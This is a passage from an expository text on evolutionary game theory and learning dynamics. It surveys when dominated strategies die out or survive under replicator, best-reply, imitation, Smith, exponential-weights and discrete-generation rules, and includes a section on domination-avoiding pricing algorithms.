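A weakly dominated strategy survives because its decline stops as soon as the payoff difference disappears. But in the higher-order dynamics of Laraki and Mertikopoulos, the decline continues after the difference disappears. In the second-order version of their learning model, a strategy's score is the sum of its running payoff totals, so a payoff determines how fast the score accelerates. The n-th order version sums the payoffs n times.

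If i strictly dominates j with a margin of at least ε, the logarithm of xⱼ/xᵢ now falls at least as fast as εtⁿ/n!, up to terms of lower order in t. For n = 2 this is ½εt². Cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma are guaranteed to fall from 99% to 1% within 9.2 units of time under the replicator equation, and within 4.3 under the second-order version with no initial movement. With all payoffs divided by 100, these times become 920 and 43. Laraki and Mertikopoulos prove by the same induction as before that iteratively dominated strategies also disappear at this faster order.

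More surprisingly, every weakly dominated strategy dies out when n is at least 2 and play starts at rest (no share is moving at time zero), however the opponents behave. In the example where D settled at one third, the logarithm of the ratio of D to U now accelerates downwards at a rate equal to R's share. The acceleration fades as R disappears, but the log-ratio keeps falling, eventually at a steady rate of about 0.76, so D vanishes.

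Momentum can also save a strategy. In another of their examples, the payoffs are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Bottom | −1, 0 | 1, 3 |

Middle strictly dominates Bottom. Once Bottom is gone, Left weakly dominates Right, because it earns more against Top and the same against Middle. But Right earns 3 against Bottom and Left earns nothing, so Right can build up speed before Bottom dies out. If Right becomes common, Middle outperforms Top. Right then does worse than Left only against Top, and Top dies out too. Right can therefore survive from some starting points, even when play begins at rest.

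Higher-order dynamics therefore guarantee one round of elimination by weak dominance, followed by iterated elimination by strict dominance. Dekel and Fudenberg derived the same procedure in 1990 by reasoning about rational players who are unsure of each other's payoffs. Such players avoid weakly dominated strategies themselves, but they cannot count on others to avoid a particular one, because an arbitrarily small change in payoffs can undo weak dominance.

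It is less clear that anyone learns this way. In the second-order version, a payoff received at time s has weight t − s at time t, so the oldest payoffs count most. Laraki and Mertikopoulos acknowledge that this seems counterintuitive, since models of learning usually discount the past. They also interpret the dynamics as describing a population whose members imitate strategies according to how well those strategies have done over the whole history of play.

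### Elimination among pricing algorithms

A cruder form of the induction works for many learning algorithms that have no growth rates. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) studies agents that choose one action per round. It defines an action as δ-dominated at time t if a single other action would have earned strictly more in all but a fraction δ of the rounds so far. An agent is domination-avoiding if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 for which it plays δ-dominated actions in at most a fraction ε of rounds in the long run, whatever its opponents do.

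If all players are domination-avoiding and each step of iterated elimination uses strict dominance by a pure strategy, the expected fraction of rounds in which they play an eliminated action tends to zero. The proof again follows the elimination one step at a time. Suppose that action a′ earns more than a against everything that the opponents play with lasting frequency. Then a can match a′ only in rounds when some opponent plays an action that has become rare. The fraction of such rounds tends to zero, so a becomes δ-dominated for any fixed δ, and the agent almost stops playing it.

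The restriction to pure dominance matters because the definition compares single actions. In the earlier game, Middle always earns 1, while Top earns 4 against one column and 0 against the other, and Bottom does the reverse. A coin toss between Top and Bottom dominates Middle. But if the opponent alternates between the columns, Middle earns more than Top in half the rounds and more than Bottom in the other half, so it is never δ-dominated for small δ, and a domination-avoiding agent may keep playing it.

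Nisan and Zerah's main application is a market with two sellers, in which the cheaper one attracts more customers but not all of them. Each seller picks from a finite grid of prices that extends above and below the competitive price, at which neither seller gains by changing her price alone. Elimination works inwards from both ends of the grid. If the highest price is well above the competitive price, the next one down earns more against every price the rival might set. Once the highest price is eliminated, the same holds for the new highest price, and so on. At the other end, prices that are too low are dominated by the next one up. Only prices within 2ε of the competitive price can survive, where ε is now the largest gap between neighboring prices. Two domination-avoiding sellers therefore end up charging roughly competitive prices in almost every round.

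This broad class includes multiplicative weights, even with a learning rate that declines over time. Multiplicative weights is a discrete-time counterpart of the exponential learning rule behind the replicator equation. The class also includes agents that run a separate domination-avoiding algorithm for each of finitely many situations, such as each possible pair of prices in the previous round.

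A more familiar standard, having no external regret, is too weak to guarantee elimination. It requires an agent to do about as well in the long run as the best fixed action would have done. Nisan and Zerah prove that two agents can meet it while both charge prices arbitrarily far above the competitive level. In their construction, both agents usually charge a high price and occasionally charge an enormous one, at frequencies that make the two cases contribute equally to profit. An agent that always undercut the usual price would give up most of the profit from the occasional rounds, and one that always charged a price suited to those rounds would attract almost no customers in the others. No fixed price does better, even though iterated elimination removes all of the prices involved.

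Q-learning agents, which try to maximize the sum of present and future rewards, are not domination-avoiding. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues (2020), they learned to keep prices high and typically earned about 70% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over competition. Nisan and Zerah ran two standard no-regret algorithms, one of them multiplicative weights, in the same market for a million steps, and both reached the competitive price. They attribute the difference to foresight. A Q-learning agent can learn that a price cut today leads to low prices tomorrow, so it may keep playing an action that earns less in every round than another would. They consider this the main limitation of their result, since sufficiently clever agents will not be domination-avoiding.

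## Which other adjustment rules eliminate dominated strategies

Many models of selection and imitation assume only that strategies with higher payoffs grow faster, while the replicator equation also makes differences in growth rate proportional to differences in payoff. How much of the elimination result still holds in the more general models depends on which payoff comparisons carry over to growth rates.

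### Four families of rules

Suppose the shares follow xᵢ′ = xᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ), where gᵢ may depend on the state of both populations and ḡ is the average of the gᵢ, weighted by the shares. The replicator equation is the case gᵢ = (Ay)ᵢ. Define the growth rate of a mixed strategy p as g_p = Σ pᵢgᵢ. Then w = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln xᵢ changes at the rate g_p − g_q, because ḡ cancels as the average payoff did before.

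If p strictly dominates q, and a higher payoff always means a higher growth rate for this pair, then w′ is positive in every state. By the same compactness argument as before, it has a positive minimum, so q dies out. Viossat distinguishes four families of rules by the pairs of strategies for which a higher payoff guarantees a higher growth rate:

| Family | Pairs for which the guarantee holds | Strictly dominated strategies that die out |
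|---|---|---|
| Monotonic | Both strategies are pure | Pure strategies that a pure strategy dominates |
| Convex monotonic | The lower-earning strategy is pure | All dominated pure strategies |
| Concave monotonic | The higher-earning strategy is pure | Pure and mixed strategies that a pure strategy dominates |
| Aggregate monotonic | All pairs | All dominated strategies, pure and mixed |

Nachbar (1990) proved the result for monotonic rules in *“Evolutionary” selection dynamics in games*. Samuelson and Zhang (1992) proved it for aggregate monotonic rules in *Evolutionary stability in asymmetric games*, and Hofbauer and Weibull (1996) proved it for convex monotonic rules in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*. Viossat extended it to the concave family. All four results extend to iterated elimination if both populations use rules from the family in question.

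Monotonic rules arise naturally from imitation. Suppose each individual occasionally meets another at random and may copy the other's strategy. The resulting rule is monotonic if copying is more likely when the other's payoff is high, when the individual's own payoff is low, or both. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* lists three versions that lead to the replicator equation itself. The probability of copying can rise linearly with the other's payoff, fall linearly with the individual's own payoff, or be proportional to the difference between the two when the other earns more.

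These models also assume that the chance of considering a strategy equals its share of the population. If people meet several others before choosing whom to copy, rare or common strategies may have an advantage unrelated to payoffs, and dominated strategies can survive.

The aggregate monotonic family is much narrower than the monotonic one. Samuelson and Zhang showed that, in two-player games, every aggregate monotonic rule is the replicator equation run at a variable speed. A single population therefore follows the same paths as under the replicator equation, but two populations can each have their own speed, so their paths may differ. In continuous time, the full theorem about mixed strategies therefore covers little beyond the replicator equation.

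### How the shape of the growth function decides

In a common special case, each strategy's growth rate is the same function f of its own payoff, gᵢ = f((Ay)ᵢ). The payoff might be an amount of food, territory or money, and f converts it into reproductive success. Any increasing f gives a monotonic rule. The rule is also convex monotonic if f is convex, concave monotonic if f is concave, and aggregate monotonic if f is linear.

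Consider the following payoffs for the row player:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| T | 9 | 1 |
| M | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 9 |

The half-and-half mixture of T and B earns 5 against either column, so it strictly dominates M. Suppose the opponents play Left and Right in long alternating stretches of equal length. Over time, T and B each grow at the average rate [f(9) + f(1)]/2, while M grows at the rate f(4):

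| f(u) | Average growth rate of T and B | Growth rate of M |
|---|---|---|
| u² | 41 | 16 |
| u | 5 | 4 |
| √u | 2 | 2 |
| ln u | 1.10 | 1.39 |

With the square or the linear function, M dies out. With the square root, M keeps pace with T and B and survives. With the logarithm, M takes over the population. All four functions are increasing, so at every moment a strategy with a higher payoff has a higher growth rate. The functions differ in how much weight they give a payoff of 9 now relative to a payoff of 1 later.

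*Evolutionary dynamics and dominated strategies* compares this to attitudes towards risk. A person with a concave utility function may prefer a guaranteed 4 to an even chance of 9 or 1, although the gamble has a higher average payoff.

Viossat generalizes the example to prove that each condition is needed. If f is continuous but not convex, there are payoffs a and b and a small ε > 0 for which

[f(a) + f(b)]/2 < f((a + b)/2 − ε)

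Let T earn a against Left and b against Right, let B earn the reverse, and let M always earn (a + b)/2 − ε. The equal mixture of T and B then dominates M by ε. But if the opponents alternate as before, M has the highest average growth rate, and its share tends to 1. The stretches have to be long only because the opponents' state must move continuously between the columns, and long stretches keep the time spent in between from mattering much.

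If f is not concave, the same construction works with the inequality reversed and +ε in place of −ε. M now dominates the mixture of T and B, but T and B grow faster on average, so M dies out. Because the opponents treat the two columns symmetrically, the ratio of T to B rises and falls within fixed limits, so neither vanishes and the dominated mixture is not eliminated.

Only linear functions are both convex and concave, so any non-linear f fails to eliminate some dominated mixed strategy. If f is not increasing, some payoff gives no faster growth than a lower one. A pure strategy that always earns the lower payoff can then survive against one that always earns the higher payoff.

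### A population that does its own alternating

One might object that these opponents follow a schedule designed to save the dominated strategy. Hofbauer and Weibull answer this objection with a game that a single population plays against itself. It adds a fourth strategy to a version of rock-paper-scissors. With illustrative numbers, the payoffs are:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 0.9 |
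| 2 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0 |

An equal mixture of strategies 1, 2 and 3 earns about 4.67 against each of those three and 0.9 against strategy 4. It therefore strictly dominates strategy 4, earning at least 0.56 more whatever the opponent plays. Under the replicator equation, every interior path converges to equal shares of the first three strategies, and strategy 4 dies out.

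If the growth rate is ln(1 + u), where u is the payoff, a tie between two of the first three strategies gives a growth rate of ln 5, or about 1.61, while a win and a loss give 1.50 on average. Under the replicator equation, a win and a loss are better than a tie, because they pay 5 on average and a tie pays 4. This comparison determines which way paths move near the boundary, where one strategy at a time is common. Under the replicator equation they move inwards. With the logarithm they move outwards, and the population spends longer and longer periods mostly playing strategy 1, then 2, then 3, and then 1 again.

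Strategy 4 does well during these periods. When almost everyone plays strategy 1, the average payoff is about 4 and strategy 4 earns 4.1, so its share grows until meeting other strategy 4 players removes the advantage. With these payoffs, that happens at 10%. Strategy 2 earns far more at that point, but it is so rare that it hardly affects the average, and it takes a long time to become common. Once it does, the population becomes about 90% strategy 2 and 10% strategy 4, and the process repeats.

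All paths that start close enough to this cycle approach it, so strategy 4 survives from a region of starting states. Hofbauer and Weibull prove that such games exist whenever growth rates are a function of current payoffs and the rule is not convex monotonic. They therefore call convex monotonicity "essentially necessary" for eliminating dominated pure strategies. They also show that some models of imitation satisfy it.

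Viossat constructs a similar example for dominated mixtures, in which a fourth strategy earns slightly more than an equal mixture of the first three. If f is convex but not linear, suitable payoffs make the fourth strategy die out from some starting states while the first three circulate. For f(u) = u², suitable payoffs are 9 for a win, 6 for a tie and 1 for a loss. Among the first three strategies, paths move away from equal shares because a tie pays more than the average of a win and a loss. Near the boundary they move back inwards because 6² is less than the average of 9² and 1². The population ends up circulating in a ring between equal shares and the boundary, where ties are frequent enough to keep the average payoff above the fourth strategy's.

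### Best replies

Under best-reply dynamics, individuals revise their strategies at a constant rate, each time switching to a best reply to the opponents' current state. The shares follow x′ = b − x, where b is that best reply. As long as one strategy is the only best reply, all other shares shrink in proportion to e^(−t), according to the solution in Sandholm's (2013) *Technical supplement to “Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics”*.

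A strictly dominated pure strategy is never a best reply, so its share falls in proportion to e^(−t) from the start, however small its disadvantage. In the prisoner's dilemma, the share of cooperators falls from 99% to 1% in 4.6 units of time, even if all payoffs are divided by 100.

Strategies removed by iterated elimination also disappear. Once the strategies removed in earlier rounds are rare enough, a strategy removed in the next round is no longer a best reply, and its share starts to fall. The delay between rounds can be much shorter than under the replicator equation. In the earlier game where R earns 99 against the disappearing strategy D, L becomes the best reply once D's share drops below 1%. Starting from even shares, this happens at time 3.9, when L's share is still 1%. R falls back to one half by time 4.6, compared with time 69 under the replicator equation.

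Best-reply dynamics eliminate dominated strategies faster than imitation does, but they require better information. An imitator only needs to observe someone else, while an individual choosing a best reply must know which strategy is best, even if nobody currently uses it. Best-reply dynamics can therefore introduce strategies that are absent from the population. Most other rules that can do this fail to eliminate all dominated pure strategies.

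Dominated mixtures can survive under best-reply dynamics. In one version of Nachbar's three-strategy example, Bottom dominates the half-and-half mixture of Top and Middle. If the opponents switch abruptly back and forth between Left and Right, the best reply is always Top or Middle, so Bottom dies out while Top and Middle persist. Viossat notes that this is unsurprising, since best-reply dynamics, under which only the highest payoff effectively counts, are a limiting case of convex monotonic rules.

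### Copying whoever just did better

A rule need not be monotone to eliminate pure strategies that another pure strategy dominates. Loginov (2019), in *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics*, studies a rule under which an individual who revises looks at one other person and copies her strategy if her latest payoff was higher. The size of the difference doesn't matter, and neither person knows how well the strategies do on average.

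This rule can favor the strategy with the lower average payoff. In one of Loginov's examples, the first strategy earns 10 against itself and 0 against the second, while the second always earns 3. If 40% of the population play the first strategy, its average payoff is 4, but its share falls because 60% of its players have earned nothing and are ready to switch.

Still, if pure strategy i strictly dominates pure strategy j, then j dies out. Players of i earn more than players of any third strategy at least as often as players of j do, because i earns more than j against each opponent.

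When an i-player and a j-player compare payoffs, the j-player may have earned more because she met an easier opponent. If they had swapped opponents, the i-player would have earned more, and in a large population the swapped case is equally likely, so the two cases cancel out. The remaining comparisons include all those in which both players met the same strategy, and in these the i-player always earned more. Strategy i therefore gains on j in every interior state. Loginov shows that this result extends to iterated elimination by pure strategies.

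Strategies that only a mixture dominates may survive. Suppose strategies 1 and 2 are equally common opponents in effect, because every strategy earns the same against both, and the payoffs are:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | α | α | α |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

If α is between 1 and 2.5, the half-and-half mixture of strategies 1 and 3 dominates strategy 2. From any interior state, the share of strategy 3 approaches one half. Strategies 1 and 3 then each earn 4 half the time and 1 the other half, so strategy 2 earns more than they do as often as it earns less. Strategy 2 survives even if α is 1.1, because earning 0.1 more counts as much as earning 2.9 less.

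### Discrete generations

So far, shares have changed continuously. Now suppose that generations do not overlap and that payoffs are numbers of offspring. Each share is then multiplied by its strategy's payoff and divided by the average payoff:

xᵢ(n + 1) = xᵢ(n)(Ay)ᵢ / (x·Ay)

This is the discrete-time replicator rule. It is linear in payoffs, like the continuous version, but it does not eliminate every dominated pure strategy.

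If the opponents in the game with T, M and B alternate between Left and Right, then over two rounds the shares of T and B are each multiplied by 9 × 1 = 9 and the share of M by 4 × 4 = 16, before dividing by the averages. M therefore gains on both by a factor of 16/9 every two rounds. If all three start with equal shares, M makes up more than 99% of the population after 20 rounds, even though the mixture of T and B earns more in every round.

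*On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1992) found that a population can produce such an outcome on its own. Its game has the same structure as the later one by Hofbauer and Weibull. Strategies A, B and C form a version of rock-paper-scissors that gives 2.35 for a win, 1 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A fourth strategy, D, earns 1.1 against each of them and 0 against itself, while the other three earn 0.1 against D. An equal mixture of A, B and C dominates D because it earns about 1.117 against each of those three and 0.1 against D.

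When D is very rare, discrete-time paths spiral outwards. Near the boundary, the current best reply is scarce and the average payoff is at most about 1.09, so D, which earns 1.1, grows. Dekel and Scotchmer prove that if D is present at the start, it dies out only when A, B and C start with exactly equal shares.

The result changes if individuals can inherit mixed strategies. In the game with T, M and B, consider a large group whose members each toss a coin every round to choose between T and B. Half of them do well each round, so the group always averages 5 offspring per member. Over two rounds it multiplies by 25, compared with 16 for a group that always plays M and 9 for groups that always play T or always play B. Dekel and Scotchmer prove that if every mixed strategy is present at first, only rationalizable strategies survive in the long run.

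Adding optimizers is less effective. Dekel and Scotchmer also consider a population in which some individuals always play D and the rest, the optimizers, choose a best reply to the previous round's population. The optimizers all choose the same strategy in each round, cycling through A, B and C. When each group makes up half of the population, an optimizer earns 1 against another optimizer and 0.1 against a D-player, or 0.55 on average. A D-player earns 1.1 against an optimizer and 0 against another D-player, which also averages 0.55. D-players do worse than optimizers when they make up more than half of the population and better when they make up less, so the two groups coexist in equal numbers.

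### Why the logarithm matters

Cabrales and Sobel (1992), in *On the limit points of discrete selection dynamics*, reconciled Dekel and Scotchmer's example with the results for continuous time. Suppose that each share is multiplied by C + gᵢ before rescaling, where the constant C is background fitness, the offspring that everyone has regardless of the game. In one round, w then changes by

Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(C + gᵢ)

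In discrete time, ln(C + gᵢ) replaces gᵢ in the continuous-time rate of change, Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)gᵢ. Because the logarithm is concave, the rule becomes concave instead of linear. The discrete replicator rule therefore still eliminates every strategy that a pure strategy dominates, but it can fail to eliminate a strategy that only a mixture dominates. Setting C = 0 gives the case in the table above where f(u) = ln u and M takes over.

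Viossat gives exact conditions for growth rates of the form f(payoff). The discrete rule eliminates all dominated pure strategies if and only if ln(C + f) is increasing and convex. It eliminates all mixtures that a pure strategy dominates if and only if ln(C + f) is increasing and concave. To eliminate mixtures that other mixtures dominate, ln(C + f) must be increasing and linear.

Background fitness weakens the effect of the logarithm, because ln(C + u) is almost a straight line over the range of payoffs when C is large. In the game with T, M and B, alternating opponents lead to the following factors over two rounds:

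| C | T and B | M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 16 |
| 3.5 | 56.25 | 56.25 |
| 10 | 209 | 196 |

The factor for T and B is (9 + C)(1 + C), which exceeds M's factor of (4 + C)² exactly when C is above 3.5. Alternating between pure columns is the best case for M, because if the opponents mix the columns within a round, the product of T's and B's factors is larger while M's factor stays the same. So when C is above 3.5, M dies out whatever the opponents do.

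The required C depends on how strongly the mixture dominates. If M always earned 4.99 instead of 4, C would have to exceed about 795. For any given game, a large enough C eliminates every dominated pure strategy, but no fixed C is large enough for all games. Viossat shows that a C that increases from round to round works for all games if it tends to infinity slowly enough that the sum of 1/C over all rounds is infinite. If C grew faster, the shares would almost stop changing before the dominated strategy had died out.

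A larger C makes each round's change in shares smaller, so the discrete rule approximates the continuous one more closely. Overlapping generations have a similar effect because only part of the population is replaced at a time. Viossat cites a 1996 result by Björnerstedt and colleagues that, in any given game, enough overlap eliminates strictly dominated strategies.

### Exponential weights

Small steps are unnecessary if the multiplier is exponential. Under exponential weights, a standard form of the multiplicative weights algorithm, each share is multiplied by e raised to the power η(Ay)ᵢ and then rescaled so that the shares add up to 1. The step size η is a positive number. Taking logarithms gives

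ln[xᵢ(n + 1)/xⱼ(n + 1)] = ln[xᵢ(n)/xⱼ(n)] + η[(Ay)ᵢ − (Ay)ⱼ]

For mixed strategies p and q, the log-ratio w changes at each step by exactly η times the payoff difference, or η(p·Ay − q·Ay). If p strictly dominates q by at least ε, then w(n) ≥ w(0) + ηεn, and the geometric mean of q's components falls at least as fast as e^(−ηεn), up to a constant factor. This bound holds for every step size because the formula for the change in w is exact.

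Against alternating opponents, two rounds multiply T and B by e^(10η) and M by e^(8η), so M's share relative to each of the others is multiplied by e^(−2η) and shrinks for any positive η. A linear multiplier of 1 + η × payoff is close to the exponential one when η is small, but it is equivalent to a background fitness of 1/η, so M dies out only if η is below 2/7.

In Viossat's notation, exponential weights have C = 0 and f(u) = e^(ηu), so ln(C + f) is linear. Conversely, if ln(C + f) is linear and increasing, the multiplier is an exponential function of the payoff. Among discrete rules that multiply each share by a function of its payoff, exponential weights are therefore the only ones that eliminate every strictly dominated strategy, pure or mixed, in every game.

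The replicator equation also gives them if payoffs stay constant for a time η and are then updated. Since payoffs are bounded, a single round can change w only by a limited amount, and the proof for iterated elimination also carries over. The step size may decline over time, provided the steps add up to infinity. It does affect how the surviving strategies move, particularly in zero-sum games.

This guarantee is stronger than the one Nisan and Zerah prove for domination-avoiding agents in general. In the earlier game, such an agent may keep playing Middle even though a coin toss between Top and Bottom dominates it. If the agent uses exponential weights with a fixed step size, its probability of playing Middle falls exponentially.

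## Adjustment rules under which dominated strategies survive

The rules that eliminate strictly dominated pure strategies in every game mostly rely on imitation or on exact best replies. Under another kind of rule, people sometimes try strategies that nobody around them uses and keep those that give a higher payoff than their previous strategy. If play settles, payoffs settle too, and people eventually abandon any strategy with a lower payoff than another. A strictly dominated strategy can therefore survive only if play never settles.

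To survive, a dominated strategy also needs something to make up for its lower payoff. While payoffs keep changing, people looking for an improvement may adopt a strategy that is currently good but not the best. Suppose one strategy earns 5, a slightly worse copy of it earns 4.9, and most people earn 1. Both strategies then attract newcomers. If people choose from a list of all strategies, they join the two in similar numbers, even if hardly anyone plays the copy yet. Under the replicator equation, newcomers join each strategy in proportion to its current share, so a rare copy attracts few of them.

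### A worse copy of scissors

Berger and Hofbauer (2006) found a game in which a strictly dominated strategy can survive. *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2011) extended their argument to two families of rules. The simplest member of one family is the Smith dynamic, under which people consider a strategy at random and switch to it at a rate proportional to how much its payoff exceeds that of their current strategy. The simplest member of the other is the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic, under which the rate is proportional to how much the new strategy's payoff exceeds the population average.

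The example starts from "bad" rock-paper-scissors, in which a loss costs more than a win brings in. Equal shares are still the only equilibrium, but under these rules paths move away from it and approach a cycle. Hofbauer and Sandholm then add a fourth strategy, Twin, which earns d less than Scissors against every opponent. With 1 for a win and −2 for a loss, the payoffs are:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Twin |
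|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Twin | −2 − d | 1 − d | −d | −d |

Suppose first that d is 0, so Scissors and Twin are identical. When they do well, they attract equal numbers of newcomers, which leaves the difference between their shares unchanged. When they do badly, the same fraction of players leaves each, which shrinks the difference. Almost every path therefore approaches a cycle on which the two shares are equal. The cycle surrounds the state where Rock and Paper have shares of 1/3 each and Scissors and Twin have 1/6 each, so Twin's share exceeds 1/6 during part of each trip around the cycle.

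Now let d be slightly above 0. Scissors then strictly dominates Twin, but the rule of motion changes only slightly. Such a small change cannot destroy an attracting set or move it far, so paths still approach a region close to the old cycle and keep going around it. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that for every rule in the two families there is a game in which, from all but an arbitrarily small part of the state space, a strictly dominated strategy's share stays above some positive level and exceeds 1/6 infinitely often. With a less symmetric version of rock-paper-scissors, any number below 1/2 can replace 1/6.

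An example shows the advantage of being rare. Let d be 0.3, and let the shares be 10% Rock, 80% Paper, 9% Scissors and 1% Twin. Rock then earns −1.5, Paper −0.1, Scissors 0.6 and Twin 0.3. Under the Smith dynamic, the share of Scissors grows by about 0.77 per unit of time and that of Twin by about 0.50. Because Twin is rarer, its proportional growth rate is almost six times as high, at about 50 compared with 8.6. Under the replicator equation, Twin's proportional growth rate would be 0.3 below that of Scissors, as in every other state.

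The replicator equation also does not pull identical strategies towards equal shares. If d is 0, the ratio of Twin to Scissors stays wherever it starts, so even a tiny disadvantage moves it steadily towards zero. Hofbauer and Sandholm combine the replicator equation, with a weight of 90%, and the Smith dynamic, with a weight of 10%, and set the payoff from a loss at −1.1. Almost all paths then approach a cycle with equal shares of the identical strategies. Making Twin slightly worse only shifts the cycle, so Twin survives. They therefore describe the known elimination results as "knife-edge cases".

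### Four conditions for survival

These arguments use the exact formulas of the two families, but it is hard to know how people revise their choices. Hofbauer and Sandholm therefore prove a second theorem that assumes only four conditions. For any rule that meets them, there is a game in which a pure strategy survives from most starting states even though another pure strategy strictly dominates it.

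| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Continuity | Small changes in payoffs or shares change the motion only slightly |
| Positive correlation | Whenever the shares are changing, their rates of change correlate positively with payoffs |
| Nash stationarity | The shares are at rest only at Nash equilibria |
| Innovation | Away from equilibrium, an unused strategy that is the best reply starts to grow |

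The replicator equation violates Nash stationarity and innovation, since a population made up entirely of cooperators never changes in the prisoner's dilemma. Best-reply dynamics violate continuity, because a tiny change in the share of people using each strategy can make everyone who revises switch to a different strategy. Hofbauer and Sandholm consider continuity realistic, since only people with extremely accurate information could react so abruptly.

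Hofbauer and Sandholm start the proof of this theorem from a three-strategy game they call the hypnodisk game, whose payoffs depend non-linearly on the shares. They do not use bad rock-paper-scissors because some rules that meet the theorem's conditions may converge in it. The hypnodisk game is built on two circles around the state of equal shares. Inside the smaller circle, common strategies pay more, so positive correlation drives paths outwards. Outside the larger circle, rare strategies pay more, and paths move inwards. Between the circles, the direction in which payoffs push the population turns gradually through 180 degrees. No state in this ring is an equilibrium, so every path that does not start at exactly equal shares enters the ring and circulates there forever.

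The next step again adds an identical copy of one strategy. A rule that meets the four conditions may treat the copy less favorably than the original, so their shares may not become equal, but innovation keeps the copy from vanishing. If the region that paths approach contained a state without the copy, then by continuity it would also contain a complete loop around the ring without the copy. On part of that loop, the original and the unused copy are both best replies. The copy would have to start growing there under the innovation condition, so the loop cannot exist. The copy's share therefore stays above some positive level, even if its payoff is slightly lower. Without equal treatment, that level may be below 1/6.

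The hypnodisk game is artificial, but non-linear payoffs also appear in models of road traffic, where delays increase non-linearly with the number of drivers. Hofbauer and Sandholm expect the same construction, adding a slightly worse copy of a strategy, to work in any game in which a rule of this kind fails to converge.

### How much worse a surviving strategy can be

Both proofs rely on continuity, so they guarantee survival only for some small d. To find out how large d can be, Hofbauer and Sandholm computed the cycles numerically for the game in the table above. The following values of d are the largest at which Twin's share keeps returning to a given level:

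| Level that Twin's share keeps reaching | Brown–von Neumann–Nash | Smith |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.22 | 0.66 |

The payoffs in the original game range only from −2 to 1, so 0.66 is a considerable disadvantage. Twin does better under the Smith dynamic because people compare its payoff with their own. Someone who is losing badly with Rock will switch to Twin even if Twin's payoff is below the population average.

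Best-reply dynamics eliminate Twin for any positive d, but Twin can survive if people make small errors. Under the logit dynamic, people who revise choose each strategy with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its payoff divided by η, which measures the noise in their choices. They therefore choose Twin e^(−d/η) times as often as Scissors, and the ratio of the two shares approaches this value in the long run. If η and d are both 0.1, Twin's share is 37% of Scissors' share. Lowering η to 0.01 reduces this to about 0.005%. Every strategy keeps some positive share under the logit dynamic, but Twin's can be substantial even when η and d are both close to zero. If d is also much smaller than η, Twin's share repeatedly approaches 2/7, because Twin and Scissors split almost equally the 4/7 peak that Scissors reaches under exact best replies.

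A sensible person who noticed that Scissors always beats Twin by d would presumably never play Twin. Hofbauer and Sandholm agree that people don't play strategies they know to be dominated, but they argue that one should not take this knowledge for granted. In a large game, people may not know what every strategy would earn in every state, or may be unable to compare them all. People are also most likely to use rules of thumb in such games. This argument is much less convincing for a game with a few options and visible payoffs.

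### Imitation that favors rare or common strategies

Dominated strategies can survive without innovation, because imitation can also favor rare or common strategies if people meet several others before choosing whom to copy. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* gives several examples.

Suppose someone meets five people: one plays strategy 1, two play strategy 2 and two play strategy 3. If she lists the strategies she has seen and picks one at random, each has a 1/3 chance, although only one person in five played strategy 1. This procedure favors rare strategies. If she considered only the strategy that most of the people she meets play, she would favor common ones.

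Rare strategies also benefit if people look for someone who does something different. Suppose a player who meets someone with her own strategy tries just one more time. A player of strategy i then considers strategy j with probability xⱼ(1 + xᵢ), because she meets a j-player either at once or after meeting another i-player. Players of a common strategy try again more often, so they are more likely to switch.

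Let there be two strategies, which always earn u₁ and u₂, with u₁ larger. If people adopt the strategy they are considering with a probability proportional to its payoff, the flows in the two directions balance when

(1 + x₂)u₁ = (1 + x₁)u₂

With r = u₂/u₁, the solution is x₂ = (2r − 1)/(1 + r), so the dominated strategy survives if it earns more than half as much as the other. Its share of the population is 20% if it earns two thirds as much, and a third if it earns 80% as much. If people try up to m times, the dominated strategy survives whenever r exceeds 1/m.

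In this example, the share of the population using each strategy settles, but individuals keep switching. They adopt a new strategy without comparing it with their current one, so some move from the better strategy to the worse one. The shares stop changing when equal numbers switch in each direction, and this resting point is not a Nash equilibrium.

An advantage for common strategies can have a stronger effect. Suppose each person meets three others at random, considers the strategy that most of them play, and again adopts it with a probability proportional to its payoff. A dominated strategy that earns 90% as much as the other then takes over the population if more than about 55% of people play it at the start. Earlier work found that a similar tendency to conform can preserve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

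If people switch only to strategies with higher payoffs than their own, a dominated strategy dies out in any two-strategy game but can survive in larger games where play keeps cycling. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* proves this with variants of the hypnodisk game, for a broad class of rules based on comparing payoffs. If the rule favors rare strategies, the dominated strategy's long-run share can stay above any chosen level below one half. If it favors common strategies, that level can be anything below 100%, provided the dominated strategy starts out more common than the one that dominates it. The dominated strategy also survived in simulations of bad rock-paper-scissors, with d equal to 0.04 and 0.08, when people tried up to four times to meet someone with a different strategy.

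If people list the strategies of those they meet and adopt a listed strategy at a rate proportional to the gain, meeting one person gives the replicator equation, and meeting more and more people approaches the Smith dynamic. Both kinds of survival result rely on the same weakness in the elimination theorem. Under standard imitation, two strategies with equal payoffs grow at exactly the same rate, but a small change in how people choose whom to copy can upset this equality.

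### Random shocks

Randomness can also let a dominated strategy survive, even under a rule that otherwise leads to the replicator equation. In Fudenberg and Harris's model, random shocks affect the growth of everyone who plays a given strategy. As in the models with discrete generations, fluctuating growth compounds to less than steady growth with the same average. In continuous time, shocks with variance σ² per unit of time reduce the growth rate of the logarithm of the number of players using the strategy by σ²/2. A strategy can therefore lose to a steadier one that has a lower average payoff.

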